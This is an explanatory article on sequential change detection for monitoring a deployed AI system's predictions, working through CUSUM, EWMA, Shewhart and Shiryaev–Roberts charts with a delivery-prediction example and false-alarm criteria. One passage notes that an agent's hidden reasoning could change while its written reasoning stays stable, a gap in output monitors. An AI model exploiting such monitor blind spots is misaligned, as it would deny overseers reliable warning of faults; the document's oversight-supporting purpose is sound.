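# Sequential change detection for monitoring an AI system's predictions

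## The problem of noticing that a predictor has changed

Sequential change detection, also called quickest change detection, is the branch of statistics that monitors observations arriving one at a time. It aims to raise an alarm soon after the process behind them changes, and seldom before. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, trace it to Walter Shewhart's work on factory quality control in the 1920s. An inspector measured products as they came off the line and wanted a signal when their quality departed from the standard. Engineers have since used the same methods on power networks, internet traffic and video surveillance. An AI system's predictions also form a sequence that can be monitored for change.

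Suppose a company uses an AI system to predict, every day, which of its deliveries will arrive late. Before relying on the system, the company tested it on 500 past deliveries. It got 450 right, an error rate of 10%. Some months later, the error rate rises to 20%. The company can detect the rise only from its record of right and wrong predictions. How soon can it do so, and how often will it raise false alarms?

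### What a single evaluation leaves open

For the test on 500 deliveries, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 7.4% to 12.6%. That interval accounts for chance in the selection of the 500 cases, but not for anything that happens after the test. An interval from a test on 50,000 cases would not account for later events either.

Widely used systems do change in this way, and their operators can take weeks to be sure of it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models between August and early September 2025, and the first user complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Similarly, when Anthropic began investigating complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code, in early March 2026, neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its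 evaluations reproduced the fault at first. So even repeating the original evaluation may miss a real decline in cases that the evaluation does not contain.

The US standards institute NIST calls it crucial to monitor AI systems after release, because their behaviour varies in ways that are hard to predict. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with practitioners on the subject in 2025. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), mostly lists gaps and open questions.

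### Why testing again after every case fails

The company could run an ordinary significance test after each delivery, but every additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. Each test would use all the results so far and reject the hypothesis that the error rate is still 10% if the p-value fell below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true.) If the error rate hasn't changed, a single test at a sample size fixed beforehand gives a false alarm about one time in twenty.

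Repeated testing inflates the false-positive rate after only a few looks. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 sequences of fair coin flips and applied a 5% test after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. In 16.5% of sequences, at least one of the five tests wrongly rejected the fair coin. Medical statisticians met this problem decades ago in clinical trials. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's calculation that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) studied online experiments that compare two versions of a web page while experimenters watch the p-value on a dashboard. In its simulations, the false-positive rate was more than double the nominal rate by 10,000 observations, an ordinary size for such experiments.

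With no limit on the number of observations, the false-positive rate goes to 100%. The test statistic is the excess of errors over the number expected, divided by the standard deviation of that excess, and the test rejects when the statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96. For a sound system, the statistic's value after 10,000 cases is almost independent of its value after 100, since 99% of the cases behind the later value are new. Its value after a million cases is almost independent of both. An endless stream therefore produces infinitely many nearly independent values, each with about a 5% chance of falling outside the range, and eventually one does. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the old name for this, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

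A stricter cutoff helps when the number of looks is known in advance. McPherson found that a cutoff of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. A company that monitors a system throughout its use can't choose a cutoff this way, because it doesn't know how many looks it will take.

Checking results often doesn't cause too many false positives if the test is designed for it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people choose between invented profiles, and checked the results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while a method designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%. Checking early can also reduce the amount of data needed. To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% risk of each kind of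 mistake, the best fixed-size test needs 280 flips. Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s stops as soon as the evidence passes one of two limits, and it needed about 140 flips on average in the simulations of *Hypothesis testing with e-values*.

Wald's coin, however, is either fair or biased from the first flip. A deployed system is typically sound first and faulty later, which exposes a second weakness in testing the whole record. Suppose the system has handled 1,000 cases at a 10% error rate when the rate doubles. Fifty cases later, the company should expect 110 errors in 1,050 cases, or 10.5%, which is far from significant. The expected excess reaches the 1.96 mark only about 204 cases after the change. A test that started exactly at the change would reach it in about 35 cases, but the company does not know where to start the test. Wang and Xie explain that because the change could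 have begun anywhere, the detector has to repeat a test over many possible starting points, and the results are correlated.

### Streams, alarms and delays

A *stream* is a sequence of observations in the order they arrive. The operator computes a *monitored score* from each observation and feeds it to the detector. For the delivery system, the score is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The *baseline* is the behaviour of the score that counts as normal, here an error rate of 10%. The *change point* is the unknown time at which the process producing the observations changes.

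Setting a baseline takes more work when the system gives different answers to the same question. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that single runs are a poor guide to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), because their success rates vary considerably between repeated trials of the same task. It proposes repeated runs to establish how much variation is normal before treating a deviation as drift.

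The *alarm time* is the observation at which the detector signals a change. It is a stopping time, meaning that the decision to stop at a given observation can depend only on that observation and earlier ones. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines a *false alarm* as an alarm before the change. If the alarm comes after the change point, the *detection delay* is the number of observations between the two.

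A detector that signals changes sooner also tends to raise more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream of normally distributed numbers with standard deviation 1, whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The change is not visible in a plot of the raw numbers. The detector raises an alarm when a running total of evidence for a change reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it signalled the change after a delay of 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have responded sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

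All this is *online* detection, where the decision has to be made while the data are still arriving. *Offline* analysis works on a finished dataset. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) lists the usual aims of offline analysis as testing whether a change occurred, estimating where, and quantifying the uncertainty. An offline analyst can use the observations on both sides of a suspected change and loses nothing by waiting. Offline analysis often follows an online alarm, because somebody has to go back through the record to find out when the trouble began.

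The stream can also come from a claim registry, a lasting record of claims or predictions, each with its probability, evidence, status and revision history. The sample claims file in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a proposal for research records that AI agents can read, gives each claim a status such as "hypothesis" or "supported", pointers to the evidence, and the result that would refute it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a log in which a claim remains after later evidence contradicts it, and a new entry records the contradiction. A registry grows in time order as claims are added, their probabilities are revised, and some reach *resolution*, when a rule stated beforehand settles them as true or false. Each of these events can yield a score to monitor, such as the size of a revision or the gap between a stated probability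 and the outcome.

### What may have changed

The delivery system's error rate could rise from 10% to 20% for several reasons, some of which involve no change to the system itself.

The error rate may have risen because the inputs changed. Suppose the system errs on 5% of domestic deliveries and 30% of cross-border ones. With 80% domestic traffic, the overall error rate is 10%. If the company expands abroad and the domestic share falls to 40%, the overall rate rises to 20%, although the system is as accurate as before on each kind of delivery.

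The relation between inputs and correct answers may have changed, which is called concept drift in machine learning. For example, a carrier closes a depot, and orders that used to arrive on time now arrive late. The order details look the same as before, but the answers that used to be correct for them are now wrong.

Or the world may have become harder to forecast. In a stormy season, whether a delivery arrives on time depends on weather that nobody could have predicted when the order came in. Strictly speaking, this also changes the relation between inputs and answers. But while a system can learn about a closed depot from new training data, no amount of data will bring its error rate back to 10% when delays depend on unpredictable storms.

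The remaining causes lie in the system itself. The supplier may have replaced the model, or somebody may have altered the tools and instructions around it. Alterations of this second kind caused Claude Code's decline in 2026. LeadDev dates three of them: a lower default reasoning setting on 4 March, a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning on 26 March, and an instruction limiting it to 25 words between tool uses on 16 April. The models themselves were not at fault, as Willison (2026) stressed, though to users the effect must have looked much like a worse model. Anthropic adds that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A single score averaged over all users would have made the three change points hard to tell apart.

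An alarm on the error rate does not rule out any of these explanations, but monitoring other scores can narrow them down. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes two standard checks. The Population Stability Index compares the present distribution of the inputs with an earlier one, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does the same for the outputs. The first would detect the company's expansion abroad but miss the closed depot. For AI agents, the paper describes a check on outputs as necessary but insufficient, and adds a check on the reasoning steps that the agent writes out before it acts. It treats those steps only as a proxy, since the hidden reasoning could change even if the written reasoning stays stable.

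### How much evidence one case carries

Detection needs a way to weigh each new case. The standard weight is the *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is after the change than before it. If *f*₀ gives the probabilities before the change and *f*₁ those after it, the log-likelihood ratio of an observation *x* is

ℓ(*x*) = ln [ *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*) ].

For the delivery system there are only two possible observations:

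| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.20 | ln 2 = +0.693 |
| Correct answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | ln (8/9) = −0.118 |

An error is twice as probable after the change, so it is evidence that the predictor has changed. A correct answer is only slightly less probable after the change, so it is weak evidence against one, and it takes about six correct answers to cancel one error. If the cases are independent, their evidence can be added, with each error contributing 0.693 and each correct answer subtracting 0.118. Ten cases with two errors therefore give 2 × 0.693 − 8 × 0.118, or about 0.44.

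The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation once the change has happened:

KL = 0.20 × 0.693 + 0.80 × (−0.118) ≈ 0.044.

Before the change, errors make up 10% of cases and the average is 0.10 × 0.693 + 0.90 × (−0.118), or about −0.037. Xie and colleagues call this switch of sign a fundamental property of the log-likelihood ratio. It holds for any pair of distinct distributions with finite divergences. A detector can use it because the sum of the log-likelihood ratios tends to drift down before the change and up afterward. For the delivery system, the drift turns upward when the true error rate passes about 14.5%.

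A KL of 0.044 is small. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a change correspond to a sum of about 3.0, which takes 67 cases on average to reach at that rate, even when the time of the change is known. The sum is also noisy. After the change, the weight of a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.32, seven times its mean, so it takes about 53 cases for the expected rise in the sum to equal one standard deviation of the sum. A jump from 10% to 40% would be far easier to detect, with a KL of 0.31. The shift in the simulated stream that Xie and colleagues plotted has a KL of only 0.005, so it is not surprising that people miss it when they look at the plot.

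Someone has to supply both error rates in this calculation. The 10% is estimated from past data, so it has a margin of error. The 20% is partly a choice. Wang and Xie note that the distribution after the change can represent either a particular fault or the smallest change worth detecting.

Adding up the weights from the first day of use would still detect a change too slowly. After 1,000 cases with a sound predictor, the total has fallen to about −37, and it would need more than 800 cases after the change to climb back to zero. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

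## How a cumulative-sum chart accumulates evidence

### Wald's test and its two boundaries

The CUSUM grew out of a test for a simpler problem. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding between two descriptions of a process that stays the same throughout. For the delivery company, the two descriptions are an error rate of 10% and one of 20%. The company adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the cases as they arrive:

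*C*ₜ = ℓ(*x*₁) + ℓ(*x*₂) + … + ℓ(*x*ₜ).

The company concludes that the error rate is 20% if the total reaches an upper boundary, and 10% if it reaches a lower one. Until then, it waits for another case. The boundaries depend on the risks the company accepts of wrongly concluding 20% (probability α) and of wrongly concluding 10% (probability β). The upper boundary is approximately ln[(1 − β)/α] and the lower one ln[β/(1 − α)]. With both risks at 5%, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94, and the test takes about 60 cases on average if the error rate is 20% and about 72 if it is 10%.

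This test works badly for a system that is sound at first and develops a fault later. It will probably end at the lower boundary after about 72 cases, so monitoring will have stopped by the time the fault appears. Removing the lower boundary doesn't help, because the total then keeps falling for as long as the system is sound. Each case before the fault adds about 0.8 of a case to the detection delay, so the longer a system has worked well, the longer a fault takes to detect.

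### Page's reset

E. S. Page published the remedy in 1954. Basseville and Nikiforov (1993) explain in *Detection of Abrupt Changes* that Page's idea was to repeat Wald's test. Whenever a test ends at the lower boundary, a new one begins with the next case. Monitoring stops only when a test reaches the upper boundary.

The lower boundary should be as high as possible, because a change can arrive in the middle of a test. If the boundary is at −2.94 and the total happens to be at −2.5 when the error rate doubles, it takes about 56 cases on average just to get back to zero. Page suggested on intuitive grounds that the lower boundary should be zero, and later proofs confirmed this. The total then never has a deficit to make up. The rule fits on one line, starting from *S*₀ = 0:

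*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₜ)), with an alarm at the first *t* for which *S*ₜ ≥ *h*.

The upper boundary *h* has to be higher than in a single Wald test, since every restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

The same formula follows from a different argument, which deals directly with the unknown starting point. Suppose the company knew that the change, if there was one, came immediately after case *k*. It would ignore the first *k* cases and add up the weights of the rest, which gives *C*ₜ − *C*ₖ. Since it doesn't know *k*, it tries every value from 0 to *t* and keeps the largest result:

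*S*ₜ = max (*C*ₜ − *C*ₖ) = *C*ₜ − min *C*ₖ, over all *k* from 0 to *t*.

When *k* = *t*, there are no cases to add up and the sum is zero, so the maximum, *S*, is never negative. The next case adds its weight to every one of these sums, so the largest remains the largest. The only new candidate is the empty sum that starts after the new case, which is zero. The new maximum is therefore the larger of zero and the old maximum plus the new weight, which is Page's formula.

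The company can therefore test every possible starting point without repeating any calculation. Wang and Xie, who give this derivation, think the CUSUM may be so popular because the operator stores only one number and the work per case stays the same however long the monitoring lasts. According to *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025), the same maximum is the basis of the likelihood-ratio test for whether a change occurred anywhere in a record.

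### Eight deliveries by hand

An error adds 0.693 to the chart, and a correct prediction subtracts 0.118. Suppose the next eight predictions are correct, correct, error, correct, error, error, correct, error.

| Case | Outcome | Weight | Plain total *C* | CUSUM *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | −0.12 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | Error | +0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Correct | −0.12 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
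| 5 | Error | +0.69 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 6 | Error | +0.69 | 1.73 | 1.96 |
| 7 | Correct | −0.12 | 1.61 | 1.84 |
| 8 | Error | +0.69 | 2.30 | 2.54 |

The first two predictions are correct, and each would take *S* from zero to −0.118, but *S* cannot go below zero. The error at case 3 raises it to 0.69. From then on, *S* is 0.24 higher than the plain total, which still includes the decreases from the two correct predictions.

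Suppose the threshold is 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases before a false alarm. The chart is at 2.54, well below the threshold, even though half of the eight predictions were wrong. This value corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 12.6, meaning that the outcomes are 12.6 times as probable if the error rate doubled at case 3 as they are if it never changed. But case 3 was chosen after the fact because it gives the highest ratio.

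Systems that are working properly also produce such clusters. At a 10% error rate, the probability of four or more errors in six given cases is about 1 in 800, and a stream of several thousand cases contains many sets of six. The chart would need seven more errors in a row to rise from 2.54 to 6.9, or ten in a row to get there from zero. Without such a run, the chart climbs slowly. At the average rise of 0.044 per case after the change, it would take about 155 cases to go from zero to 6.9. The resets shorten this to about 130 because each one cancels some downward movement.

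### Dating the change from the last zero

After an alarm, the company can use the CUSUM to estimate when the trouble began. The estimate is the first case after the chart was last at zero. The plain total was at its minimum when the chart was last at zero, so summing from the next case gives the largest sum. In the table, the last zero is at case 2, so the estimated start of the change is case 3.

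In *The CUSUM algorithm*, Granjon (2014) simulated normally distributed observations whose mean rose by one standard deviation at observation 1,000. With a threshold of 100, the alarm came at observation 1,201, and the change time estimated from the last zero was observation 1,001, one later than the true change.

The delivery company should expect a less accurate estimate, because Granjon's shift has a KL divergence of 0.5, about eleven times that of a doubled error rate. In the eight cases above, the likelihood ratio is 12.6 for a change at case 3, 11.2 for a change at case 2 and 10.0 for a change at case 1, so the data hardly distinguish between them. The estimate tends to be too early if a couple of chance errors just before the change leave the chart above zero, and it is too late if a run of correct predictions after the change brings the chart back to zero. For a change this small,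 the estimate could easily be off by several dozen cases. Anyone comparing the estimated date with a log of software updates should therefore also check updates some way before and after it.

An operator who wants to continue monitoring after an alarm can restart the chart at zero. *Testing randomness* (2019) defines the procedure as a series of alarms, each depending only on the observations since the previous one.

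### A shift in a mean, and changes in both directions

Many monitored scores are not simply right or wrong. The delivery system might predict an arrival time, for example, and the score could be the number of minutes by which the parcel arrives after that time. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ, and the company wants to detect a rise in the mean by an amount δ. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation is

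ℓ(*x*) = (δ/σ²) × (*x* − μ₀ − δ/2).

The factor δ/σ² is the same for every observation, so the company can leave it out and rescale the threshold instead. The chart becomes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ₀ − *k*), with *k* = δ/2.

The term *k* is the *allowance*. An observation raises the chart only if it exceeds the normal mean by more than the allowance. Without it, a sound system's scores would average zero, and chance alone would carry the chart over the threshold fairly soon. Suppose prediction errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and the company wants to know when parcels begin to arrive 10 minutes late on average. The allowance is then 5 minutes. A parcel that arrives 12 minutes late adds 7 to the chart, and one 3 minutes late subtracts 2. The threshold of 6.9 becomes 6.9 × 20²/10, or 276 minutes.

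This chart detects only a rise. For changes in both directions, the company runs a second chart alongside it, with the signs reversed:

*S*⁻ₜ = max(0, *S*⁻ₜ₋₁ − *x*ₜ + μ₀ − *k*).

The two-sided version raises an alarm when either of its two charts reaches the threshold. *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (2016) credits this version to Page as well. The second chart adds false alarms. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 5 standard deviations, the two charts together run for an average of 465 observations before a false alarm. Either chart alone would run about twice as long.

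Hospitals use two-sided charts on yes-or-no outcomes. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes one for surgeons' results, with one score for deteriorating care and another for improving care. It uses the same kind of weights as the delivery example. An AI system's operator also has reason to investigate apparent improvements. If a carrier stops reporting late parcels, every "on time" prediction will count as correct, and the recorded error rate will fall even though the predictions are no better.

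Unlike shifts in a normal mean, rises and falls in an error rate are not equally easy to detect. A fall from 10% to 5% has a KL divergence of only 0.017, compared with 0.044 for a rise from 10% to 20%. At 0.017 per case, the sum takes over 400 cases to climb from zero to 6.9.

### When the assumed change is wrong

The weights of 0.693 and −0.118 assume that the error rate rises to exactly 20%. If it really rises to some other value *p*, the average movement per case, before any resets, is

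0.693*p* − 0.118(1 − *p*) = 0.811*p* − 0.118.

This is positive only if *p* exceeds about 14.5%. The table gives the average delay for several values of *p*, assuming a threshold of 6.9 and a chart at zero when the change occurs. The delays come from Wald's approximations, which ignore how far the last case carries the chart past the threshold, so the true delays are slightly longer.

| True error rate after the change | Average movement per case | Average delay in cases |
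|---|---|---|
| 12% | −0.020 | 3,100 |
| 14.5% | 0 | 580 |
| 15% | +0.004 | 470 |
| 20% | +0.044 | 130 |
| 30% | +0.125 | 52 |
| 40% | +0.207 | 32 |

If the change is larger than assumed, the alarm still comes quickly. A jump to 40% would take about 32 cases to detect, compared with about 19 if the weights were designed for 40%. If the change is smaller than assumed, the delay can be very long. At error rates below 14.5%, the chart has no upward drift, so only a chance cluster of errors can trigger an alarm. A rise to 12%, which means a fifth more wrong predictions, would go undetected for thousands of cases.

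The company could design the chart for a smaller rise, to 15%. The sum would then start to drift upward at a true rate of about 12.4%, but a jump to 40% would take 53 cases to detect. Granjon recommends choosing the most likely size of change, or the smallest if several sizes are possible, and notes that the chart is optimal only for the size chosen. Other methods cover a range of sizes at once but require more computation.

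A mistake about the baseline mostly leads to false alarms. If the normal error rate is 10%, the same approximations give an average of about 27,000 cases before a false alarm at a threshold of 6.9, far more than the guaranteed 1,000. But the company's test on 500 past deliveries was compatible with a rate as high as 12.6%, and at that rate the average falls to about 1,900 cases. I think a mistake about the baseline is more serious in practice than one about the 20%, because the company will have chosen the 20% deliberately but could easily mistake the 10% estimate for a fact.

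One response is to keep estimating the baseline while the chart runs. When Granjon did this on his simulated data, estimating both the normal mean and the variance from the observations so far, the alarm came at observation 1,278 instead of 1,201. Part of the extra delay is inherent to this method, because observations after the change also enter the estimate and move the baseline toward the fault.

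### Three other charts on the same cases

The *Shewhart chart*, which is older than the CUSUM, judges each observation by itself. In the version that Xie and colleagues describe, it raises an alarm when a single log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. This is nearly useless when each observation is just a right or wrong prediction. If the threshold is below 0.693, the chart raises an alarm at the first error, here at case 3, and gives a false alarm every ten cases on average when the system is sound. If the threshold is higher, the chart never raises an alarm.

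The company therefore has to group the cases. It could take them in batches of five and raise an alarm at four or more errors in a batch. A sound system would cause a false alarm about once in 11,000 cases. If the system broke down completely and got every prediction wrong, the alarm would come within four to eight cases, whereas a CUSUM starting at zero would need ten. But if the error rate only doubled, the alarm would take about 740 cases on average, compared with 130 for the CUSUM. Batches of 50 with an alarm at 12 errors would detect the doubled rate in about 170 cases, but a complete breakdown can go unreported until the end of a batch.

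The Shewhart chart detects abrupt, very large changes fastest. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given rate of false alarms, it has the highest probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. The chart is slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier observations. According to SAS's software manual *XCHART Statement*, the CUSUM has a particular advantage for shifts between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations.

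The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, keeps the earlier observations but gives them less and less weight. With *x* = 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, its formula is

*Z*ₜ = (1 − λ)*Z*ₜ₋₁ + λ*x*ₜ.

A small λ gives a long memory, which works better for detecting small changes, while a large λ works better for large ones. The next table uses λ = 0.1 and starts *Z* at the normal error rate of 0.10. Its last column shows the third alternative, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which is discussed later.

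| Case | Outcome | CUSUM *S* | EWMA *Z* | Shiryaev–Roberts *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 | 0.090 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Correct | 0 | 0.081 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Error | 0.69 | 0.173 | 5.4 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.58 | 0.156 | 5.7 |
| 5 | Error | 1.27 | 0.240 | 13.3 |
| 6 | Error | 1.96 | 0.316 | 28.6 |
| 7 | Correct | 1.84 | 0.284 | 26.3 |
| 8 | Error | 2.54 | 0.356 | 54.6 |

The EWMA's limit is commonly set three standard deviations above the normal level, which gives 0.306 here. The EWMA passes this limit at case 6, when the CUSUM is less than a third of the way to its threshold. However, the EWMA's limit is much laxer. Starting from 0.10, three errors in a row are enough to pass it, and a sound system makes three errors in a row about once in 1,100 cases. Other clusters of errors can pass it too. A fair comparison must first give both charts the same false-alarm rate, as Neuburger, Walker and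 colleagues (2017) did in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*.

With well-chosen settings, the EWMA performs about as well as the CUSUM on small and moderate changes that persist. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated the monitoring of medical practices that order unnecessary bone scans. The EWMA detected a change after 5.5 quarters on average, two kinds of CUSUM took 6.7 and 7.2, and a Shewhart chart for proportions took 23. The EWMA is also easier to read, because its value is a recent error rate.

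The *Shiryaev–Roberts statistic* is the CUSUM's closest relative. Its formula is

*R*ₜ = (1 + *R*ₜ₋₁) × *f*₁(*x*ₜ)/*f*₀(*x*ₜ), with *R*₀ = 0.

The likelihood ratio is 2 for an error and 8/9 for a correct prediction. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) write the CUSUM in the same form as *R*, with max(1, previous value) in place of (1 + previous value). The CUSUM keeps only the largest likelihood ratio across the possible starting points, while *R* adds them all up. Changes that began at cases 1 to 8 have likelihood ratios of 10.0, 11.2, 12.6, 6.3, 7.1, 3.6, 1.8 and 2.0. The largest is 12.6, whose logarithm is the CUSUM's 2.54, and the sum is 54.6. If nothing has changed, the expected value of *R* after eight cases is 8. The threshold for *R* that corresponds to the CUSUM's 6.9 is 1,000, so *R* doesn't raise an alarm either.

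Which of the two methods is faster depends on how one measures delay. The CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay, while Wang and Xie report that Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a delay averaged over the possible change points. Shiryaev–Roberts therefore suits a fault that could arrive at any time in a long period of use. The difference is small when false alarms are rare, since both delays have the same leading term in the formulas that Xie and colleagues give. The CUSUM makes it easier to date the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic *R* never returns to zero, so an operator using it has to go back to the record and compare the starting points.

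## The trade-off between false alarms and detection delay

The delivery company's threshold of 6.9 is one compromise between quick detection and few false alarms. According to *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), the usual way to choose a compromise is to limit false alarms and then look for the detector with the smallest average loss from delay. The company therefore has to decide what kind of limit to set and how to define delay.

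### Two ways to limit false alarms

The *average run length* (ARL) is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The company can set a target γ and accept only detectors whose ARL is at least γ. Alternatively, it can cap the probability that the detector ever raises a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. If *T* is the alarm time and the subscript ∞ means that no change ever comes, the two limits are

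E∞[*T*] ≥ γ and P∞(*T* < ∞) ≤ α.

Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, stresses how different the cap and the ARL target are. Under the cap, the probability that a sound system never causes an alarm must be at least 1 − α. An ARL target allows a false alarm to be certain in the long run. Any detector with a finite ARL will eventually raise one, because if the wait could last forever with positive probability, its average would be infinite. For the delivery chart, ten errors in a row are enough to take it from zero to 6.9. A sound system has a tiny but constant chance of producing such a run in any ten cases, so it will eventually produce one in an endless stream.

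Capping the total false-alarm risk makes detection slower the longer the system works well. One simple way to keep the total risk at 5% is to start a new test at every case *k* and allow that test a false-alarm probability of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)), since these probabilities add up to 0.05. The test starting at case 1 then needs a log-likelihood ratio of 3.7, which takes about 83 cases to reach after the error rate doubles. The test starting at case 1,000 needs 16.8, or about 379 cases, and the one starting at case 100,000 needs 26, or about 586. A better allocation would slow this growth but couldn't stop it, because a fixed total risk leaves less and less for each later stretch of an endless stream. The cap therefore suits monitoring with an end date, or alarms that trigger an action the company can't reverse, such as permanently withdrawing a product. For open-ended monitoring, an ARL target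 is more practical.

The target has to make sense in hours or days as well as in observations. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that takes 30 samples an hour. A standard Shewhart chart has a false-alarm probability of 0.0027 per sample, so its ARL is about 370 samples, which at this factory means a false alarm every 12.3 hours of production on average. On the factory's data, such charts would have stopped production far more often than the existing rules did.

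### What a large average can hide

Because the ARL is an average, a few very long runs can offset many short ones. For example, a detector could toss a coin before it starts, then raise an alarm at the first case on heads or stay silent until case 1,999 on tails. Its ARL would be 1,000, but half its users would get a false alarm at the first case. Ramdas credits Mei with warning in 2008 that a detector with a large ARL can still have a substantial risk of early false alarms.

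The average ARL can also mislead without a coin toss. Suppose the company runs the same chart at many depots, and half have a normal error rate of 10% while the rest, unknown to the company, have a normal rate of 12.6%. With a threshold of 6.9, the ARL is about 37,000 cases in the first half and 2,200 in the second. (Wald's approximations give only 27,000 and 1,900, because they ignore how far the last error carries the chart past the threshold.) The average over all depots is nearly 20,000, about nine times the ARL at the depots where most of the false alarms occur.

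The problem is much smaller if the baseline is correct and the observations are independent. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for a broad class of detectors, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential when the threshold is high. The ARL then determines the whole distribution, and the probability of a false alarm within *n* cases is about 1 − exp(−*n*/ARL). With an ARL of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in the first 100 cases and 50% in the first 693. For a CUSUM with *h* = ln γ, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* cases is at most *t*/γ.

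*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) compared this formula's predictions with real alarms on blood tests from heart-attack patients. At a threshold with an ARL of about 180 measurements, the formula predicts that 28% of patients whose potassium level doesn't change will have an alarm within 60 measurements. Among patients who survived, 39% did. At a stricter threshold, with an ARL of about 1,203, the formula predicts 5%, but 23% of survivors had an alarm. The study concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, but by less. That may well be right, but a baseline that fits the patients badly would produce the same excess of alarms.

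Dependence between observations can also shorten the ARL. A test with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step has an ARL of 1,000 if the steps are independent. Without independence, *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves only that the ARL is at least 1/(2 × 0.001) + 1/2, or 500.5. In the worst case, the false alarm always comes within 1,000 steps and is equally likely at each, so on average it comes halfway through.

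A company worried about early false alarms can instead limit the risk of one within a window. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a limit on the probability of a false alarm in any *m* successive observations, given that none has occurred before, and notes that for a suitable *m* this limit is stricter than an ARL target. The coin-tossing detector would fail it because the risk in its first window is 50%. If the run length is exponentially distributed, a 1% risk in any 500 cases corresponds to an ARL of about 50,000.

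### Lorden's, Pollak's and Shiryaev's problems

The average delay depends on when the change occurs and on the chart's value at that moment. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) points out that no detector with a given ARL has the smallest delay for every possible change point. A criterion therefore has to use either the worst case or an average.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, took the most pessimistic view. Much of his early work on change detection came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Let ν be the first observation after the change. Lorden's delay is the largest value of

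Eᵥ[(*T* − ν + 1)⁺ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵥ₋₁]

over every change point ν and every possible record before it. The superscript plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. For the delivery chart, the worst record is one that leaves *S* at zero just as the error rate doubles.

Pollak proposed a milder criterion in 1985. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, still considers the worst change point but averages over the records that could have preceded it without causing a false alarm:

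the largest value of Eᵥ[*T* − ν + 1 | *T* ≥ ν] over every ν.

For the CUSUM, the two criteria give the same number. Wang and Xie explain that this is because a chart above zero when the change arrives has a head start, so the average delay is longest when the change comes at the first observation, where the chart is certain to be at zero. For other detectors, the two criteria can differ. Lorden's criterion fits a fault whose timing may depend on the record, for example when an attacker watches the company's chart and tampers with the system at the worst moment. Pollak's average seems more natural for a fault such as a broken data feed, whose timing doesn't depend on the chart.

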